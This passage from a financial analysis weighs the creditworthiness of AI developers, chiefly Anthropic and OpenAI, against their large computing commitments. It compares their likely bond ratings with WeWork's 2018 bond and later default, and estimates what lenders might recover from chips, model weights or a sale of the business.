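But SpaceX can fall back on Starlink's revenue and, in the agencies' view, postpone much of its spending. Anthropic sells little besides its models and has already signed contracts for its spending. Some of those contracts are flexible. Cape Fear Advisors describes one under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, and either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore cut costs in a slump, but SpaceX could also withdraw the computing when demand is high.

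Tony Trzcinka, the bond manager at Impax, partly agrees with the bankers. He thinks Anthropic's balance sheet justifies an investment-grade rating at its current leverage, but that the rating will depend on how the agencies view its future payments and short history.

### Why investors expect BB

Blackstone had expected Anthropic to become investment-grade, but by late October it was telling investors that the rating could be lower. The warning is somewhat credible because Blackstone planned to sell part of its junior debt from the October chip deal and had little to gain from making that debt look riskier. In November, after the share sale, managers of large bond funds told the Wall Street Journal that they expected a rating in the BB range.

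S&P's analysts, who had underestimated Oracle's spending, sounded wary before any rating decision. Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) quotes them as writing that AI spending keeps rising faster than they expect and that "financings are becoming more complicated and less transparent".

Anthropic's results are hard to forecast even a few months ahead. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Anthropic then reported an operating loss of $0.6 billion and an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion. Errors of that size are small compared with its cash, but an investment-grade rating would depend on forecasts for 2028, when its commitments average nearly $10 billion a month.

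GlobalCapital warns the rating agencies not to replace free cash flow and leverage with new measures that suit AI companies. It argues that lenders take comfort from a high share price, but a company cannot repay debt with it. That is true of the price alone, but Anthropic has now turned part of its valuation into $117.6 billion of cash. The magazine's comparison with 2008 is more persuasive. The agencies misjudged mortgage debt when the dangers were hard to see, but thousands of people have already pointed out the dangers of AI lending, so the magazine expects everyone to blame the agencies if they say yes and are wrong.

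A BB rating would mainly limit how fast Anthropic could borrow, and would not threaten its survival in the next few years. High-yield indexes cap each borrower at roughly $30 billion, which would cover only three months of Anthropic's average payments between late 2027 and 2030. To borrow more, the company would need suppliers' guarantees, private lenders or more convertible notes.

### OpenAI

*Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that OpenAI said in June 2026 it had confidentially filed for a share sale but had not decided on the timing, and that "it may be a while". Press reports have since pointed to 2027. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders have to rely on a few announcements, leaks and estimates.

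| OpenAI | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing from Oracle | $300 billion over about five years | Contract |
| Computing from Microsoft | $250 billion | Both companies announced it in October 2025 |
| Bank credit line | $4 billion, with an option for $2 billion more | OpenAI announced it in October 2024 |
| Operating loss, first half of 2025 | $7.8 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion | Press report |
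| Yearly revenue rate, July 2026 | About $35 billion | Estimate |
| Training costs in 2028 | $121 billion | Leaked projection |
| Value when it lists | Over $2 trillion | Investors' expectation |

Brookhart and colleagues put Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue at about $100 billion in July, and GlobalCapital put Anthropic's at $65 billion that month. Subtracting gives about $35 billion for OpenAI, but the companies may define annualized revenue differently, so this estimate could be off by several billion dollars.

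The training-cost projection is even weaker. Galileo Research takes it from a Wall Street Journal report on confidential documents, which also put Anthropic's peak training costs at about $30 billion. Both companies' plans have changed quickly since then, and OpenAI's figure is a forecast, not a commitment to any supplier.

OpenAI's position still looks weaker than Anthropic's. Once Oracle's data centres are all open, OpenAI will owe Oracle about $60 billion a year, well above its estimated revenue in July, and it will also have to pay Microsoft, its staff and others. Its $4 billion credit line would cover less than four weeks of the Oracle payments. In 2025 the two companies' losses were similar relative to revenue, with Anthropic's operating loss exceeding $8 billion on revenue of about $4.6 billion. Anthropic has since come close to breaking even, but no published accounts show whether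 OpenAI has.

If OpenAI's EBITDA is negative, S&P would probably class it as highly leveraged. If S&P also judged its business to be fair or weak, its starting grade would be b or b-, four or five notches below Anthropic's likely rating. Large cash reserves could add one notch. The bankers' arguments about growth and demand apply to both companies, but their cash flow argument so far applies only to Anthropic.

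When S&P cut Oracle's rating, it treated OpenAI as dependent on continued funding from investors. That dependence could satisfy one of S&P's conditions for a CCC rating. Whether OpenAI is also vulnerable to missing a payment depends largely on how much cash it has and how soon it must pay its suppliers. A prospectus would disclose both.

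## How far WeWork's bond is a guide to AI developers

Commentators have compared OpenAI with WeWork since at least late 2023, but not all in the same sense. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks people may come to see OpenAI as "the WeWork of AI". His main complaint is about its value. The Next Web's *Gary Marcus warns OpenAI’s IPO could drag Nvidia, Oracle, and CoreWeave down* (2026) reports that he expects rivals to catch up and price wars to prevent profits. He also thinks a weak share sale by OpenAI could hurt lenders across the industry, though he says nobody knows how badly.

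Poleg is more interested in costs. WeWork bought long leases and sold short ones, and its spending grew faster than its sales. Poleg thinks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is making a similar promise of later profits. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) finds much the same mismatch at Anthropic.

The phrase "WeWork 2.0" comes from Jeffrey Moerdler, a data-centre lawyer at Haynes Boone, who applied it to neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing, often from buildings they lease for 15 years. Allwork.Space (2026) reports similar worries among executives at an industry event. Zitron, in *Concentration Risk*, instead compares AI developers with subprime mortgage borrowers, whose payments were low at first and then jumped. He expects the developers' payments to start jumping in 2027.

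On the narrower question of borrowing, WeWork's bond gives rise to two opposite arguments.

### "WeWork sold a bond, so AI developers can"

In April 2018 WeWork sold investors $702 million of notes, even though its losses were larger than its revenue. Bell's *WeWork wins out as US HY buyers warm to cash burning companies* reported then that the high-yield market was welcoming highly valued companies that had yet to make money, and named WeWork and Netflix, though Netflix was profitable. This precedent helps AI developers only if they are at least as creditworthy as WeWork was, buyers are similarly willing to lend to unprofitable companies, and the market can absorb much larger sums.

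Anthropic passes the first test easily. It roughly breaks even, and Mowshowitz points out that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. OpenAI may not pass. Zitron gives its 2025 operating expenses as $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, a loss of 160% of revenue. WeWork's loss in 2017 was 105% of revenue. For the second quarter of 2026, Zitron puts OpenAI's loss at 183% of revenue.

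Buyers' mood can change quickly. Business Insider later described 2018 as a hot point in the bond market, but Global Finance reports that WeWork's notes still fell 8% in their first two weeks, wiping out the first year's interest. BloombergQuint's *Junk Bond Market Signals WeWork to Look Elsewhere for New Cash* explains that investors typically cut off the riskiest borrowers first in turbulent times. CoreWeave has had a similar experience. In April 2026 it enlarged a sale of bonds and convertible notes, then sold another $1 billion of bonds because investors wanted more, according to The Information. Patience reports that by 19 November its unsecured bonds yielded around 15%.

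The bigger problem with the comparison is size. WeWork's $702 million bond would cover less than four days of the payments Anthropic must make in the year to September 2027. Even the roughly $2.5 billion of orders for the bond would cover less than two weeks.

Bonds sold by 2026 are better evidence than WeWork's. The Next Web reports that AI infrastructure companies had raised about $30 billion of high-yield bonds by June of that year. But Octus found that only CoreWeave had sold ordinary high-yield bonds on its own credit. The others financed single data centres and gave lenders a claim on the building. Lenders have therefore spread their money over many secured projects, which is very different from lending $25 billion unsecured to one developer.

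So WeWork's sale shows that losses alone don't stop a company from selling a bond. Amazon had already shown that twenty years earlier.

### "WeWork defaulted, so AI developers may"

Those who see WeWork's bond as a warning about AI developers cite the company's long commitments, short customer contracts and flattering earnings measures. Their argument holds only if AI developers share these features and the features caused WeWork's default.

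The next table tests the first premise for Anthropic. Because the past year's revenue understates the size of a fast-growing company, the table also shows the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. For WeWork, this annualized figure is an estimate that assumes steady growth through 2017. Anthropic's revenue for the past twelve months comes from Sacra, which reports that large customers paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total.

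| | WeWork, early 2018 | Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, past 12 months | $0.89 billion | $35.3 billion |
| Latest quarter × 4 | About $1.1 billion | $68 billion |
| **All commitments** | $18 billion | $900.9 billion |
| Compared with past 12 months' revenue | 20 times | 26 times |
| Compared with latest quarter × 4 | 16 times | 13 times |
| **Payments due in the first four to five years** | $5 billion | $451.6 billion |
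| Compared with past 12 months' revenue | 5.6 times | 12.8 times |
| Compared with latest quarter × 4 | 4.4 times | 6.7 times |
| **Revenue growth** | 103% in 2017 | 47% in the latest quarter alone |
| **Operating loss** | 105% of revenue | 3% of revenue |
| **Company's own adjusted earnings** | +26% of revenue | +15% of revenue |
| **Cash** | $2.0 billion | $249 billion, after the share sale |
| Compared with the first four to five years' payments | 40% | 55% |
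| **Customer contracts** | Often month to month | Mostly pay-per-use, often with little or no notice to leave |

WeWork's multiple of 20 is based on a full year and Anthropic's 13 on an annualised quarter, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic has promised less for its size. When both companies are measured on the same basis, whichever is used, Anthropic's payments over the first few years are heavier than WeWork's were. In Anthropic's favour, its commitments include most of its running costs, while WeWork had to pay for staff, cleaning and electricity on top of its rent.

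The customer contracts are also similar. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic earned in the second quarter. The company is trying to change this by offering discounts to customers that commit to minimum spending for several years.

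Some of those customers may be fragile too. Zitron cites data from the payments company Ramp in which 1% of customers provide 80% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's business revenue, though the data leave out some of the largest companies. Many of these customers are AI start-ups that depend on venture capital. If that funding stopped, they would cut their spending just when the developers found it hardest to sell shares. Zitron goes too far in calling this revenue "artificial", since the customers do pay while their funding lasts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy. Anthropic would lose some of that revenue if it enforced the policy.

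For now, though, customers want more than Anthropic can supply. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using its Claude models said usage limits or capacity shortages had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. In 2017, by contrast, 19% of WeWork's desks were empty.

The parallel is weakest on earnings measures. WeWork's adjustments improved its 2017 result by 131% of revenue, and Anthropic's improved its third-quarter result by 18%. Anthropic's measure also deducts computing costs, including those for training.

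The second premise, that these features caused WeWork's default, is only partly right. IWG, the owner of Regus, has long taken leases lasting years and rented out the space for months at a time. Its American business went bankrupt in 2003, but the group survived, and Fitch rated it BBB in 2024. By then IWG was opening many of its new sites without taking on the lease itself. Its history suggests that the mismatch between long leases and short rentals is dangerous but that a company can manage it.

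WeWork failed because its buildings earned too little and it ran out of investors to cover the shortfall. In 2017, an 8% fall in revenue would have wiped out what its locations earned. At Anthropic, a fall of about 15% would wipe out the adjusted profit if costs did not change. This margin is also small, which makes Anthropic's cash and growth important.

### If revenue keeps growing, and if it stops

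Anthropic added $5.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion it added in the second. Cape Fear Advisors project two paths for revenue over the next four quarters, one in which this slowdown continues and one in which revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter. At the end of September 2027, Anthropic would still owe $830.2 billion of its current commitments, including $380.9 billion due by the end of 2030.

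| Path | Revenue, next four quarters | All remaining commitments | Payments due by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% growth a quarter | $193.6 billion | 4.3 times revenue | 2.0 times |
| Slowing growth | $81.7 billion | 10.2 times | 4.7 times |
| No growth | $68 billion | 12.2 times | 5.6 times |

A year of fast growth would make Anthropic's commitments look manageable only if the company signed no new ones, and it is signing contracts quickly, as WeWork did. WeWork's revenue roughly tripled between 2017 and the year to June 2019, to about $2.6 billion. But its lease commitments rose to about $47 billion over the same period, according to its 2019 prospectus, so they were still 18 times revenue.

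If revenue stalled, Anthropic's cash would still last for years, while WeWork ran short within weeks of shelving its share sale.

Some of Anthropic's commitments might also disappear in a credit squeeze. Patience reports that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a neocloud that missed a lease deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion with another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing Nscale has not yet found. WeWork's landlords already had their buildings, so tighter credit did not reduce the rent WeWork owed. But most of Anthropic's conditional payments fall after September 2027, and each cancelled contract would leave it with less computing to sell.

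Anthropic would cut costs faster by cancelling its two SpaceX contracts, which Cape Fear Advisors estimated would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. But it cannot give notice until January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other.

The warning applies better to OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* puts OpenAI's purchase commitments at about $665 billion. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its yearly revenue rate at more than $40 billion in August, so the commitments were up to 17 times revenue. That is close to WeWork's ratio on the same basis. OpenAI also does not expect positive cash flow until 2030.

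WeWork's default remains a warning only that a company with large fixed payments and heavy losses can run out of money while its revenue is still growing, if shareholders stop funding it. OpenAI faces that danger now, while Anthropic would face it only if it went back to losing large sums and spent most of its cash. Because WeWork is a single case, lenders can't use its default to estimate how likely either company is to fail.

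### What lenders could sell

WeWork's lenders had little to sell because the company rented its buildings. A lease is worth something to a buyer only if the rent is below the market rate, and by 2023 many of WeWork's rents were above it. The lenders could not sell the partitions and kitchens either, because those stay with the landlord.

The law helped WeWork's bondholders by capping landlords' claims. When a bankrupt American company breaks a property lease, the landlord can claim about one year's rent or 15% of the remaining rent, whichever is more, up to about three years' rent. Suppliers of chips and computing face no such cap, although they must subtract what they can earn by reselling. On a broken ten-year contract worth $100 million, a landlord could claim about $15 million, while a computing supplier that resold the capacity at half price could claim $50 million. An AI developer's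 bondholders might therefore have to share the company's assets with creditors who have much larger claims than WeWork's landlords had.

Chips are easier to sell than office leases, but Anthropic owns few chips. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The chips it uses mostly protect its suppliers' lenders.

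How well they do so depends on how fast the chips lose value. Fortune (2025) reported that the price of renting Nvidia's Hopper chips, which date from 2022, had fallen dramatically in a year as better chips arrived. CoreWeave planned to spread the cost of its chips over six years, but some analysts thought their value would be gone in half that time. Suppose a lender pays the full price of $100 of chips and the borrower repays in five equal yearly parts:

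| After | Debt left | Chips worth, if they last six years | If they last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $80 | $83 | $67 |
| 2 years | $60 | $67 | $33 |
| 3 years | $40 | $50 | $0 |

If the chips last six years, they are always worth slightly more than the debt. If they last three, a default after two years leaves the lender $27 short. Contrary Research reports that lenders heavily discount chips as collateral, which suggests they fear the second case. Fisher, an executive at Lambda, told The Information that such worries are overdone and that Lambda's customers are as loyal as cable subscribers. His argument is about rental income, though, and does not show what the chips would sell for.

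More recent evidence is more favorable to lenders. The high price Anthropic paid for short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that machines already in service can earn a lot during a shortage. But Anthropic's own demand accounts for much of that shortage, so the price would probably be far lower if Anthropic defaulted.

Zitron estimates that everyone except Anthropic and OpenAI spends about $22 billion a year on AI computing. This is his own rough figure and may well be too low, but even three times that amount would be only a little more than half of the $117 billion a year that Anthropic owes on average from late 2027 to 2030.

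The other asset is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A lender could in theory seize and sell them, but they lose value even faster than chips. Epoch AI warns that rivals may force a developer to replace a model before it has earned back its cost, and GlobalCapital notes that Chinese companies already offer cheaper alternatives.

Suppose a model could earn its buyer $2 billion a month after computing costs, and rivals will overtake it in six months. The weights would be worth at most $12 billion, and a three-month wait for the bankruptcy court to approve a sale would halve that. The buyer would also need chips, and engineers who know the model. No lender has yet had to sell a leading model's weights after a default, so nobody knows what buyers would pay.

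A large technology company would more likely buy the whole business, with its staff and customers. Anthropic was worth nearly $1.5 trillion when it priced its shares. Selling it for even 5% of that would raise nearly $75 billion, enough to repay $25 billion of unsecured bonds three times over if no one else had a claim. But if suppliers claimed $400 billion for broken contracts, bondholders would get about 18 cents on the dollar.
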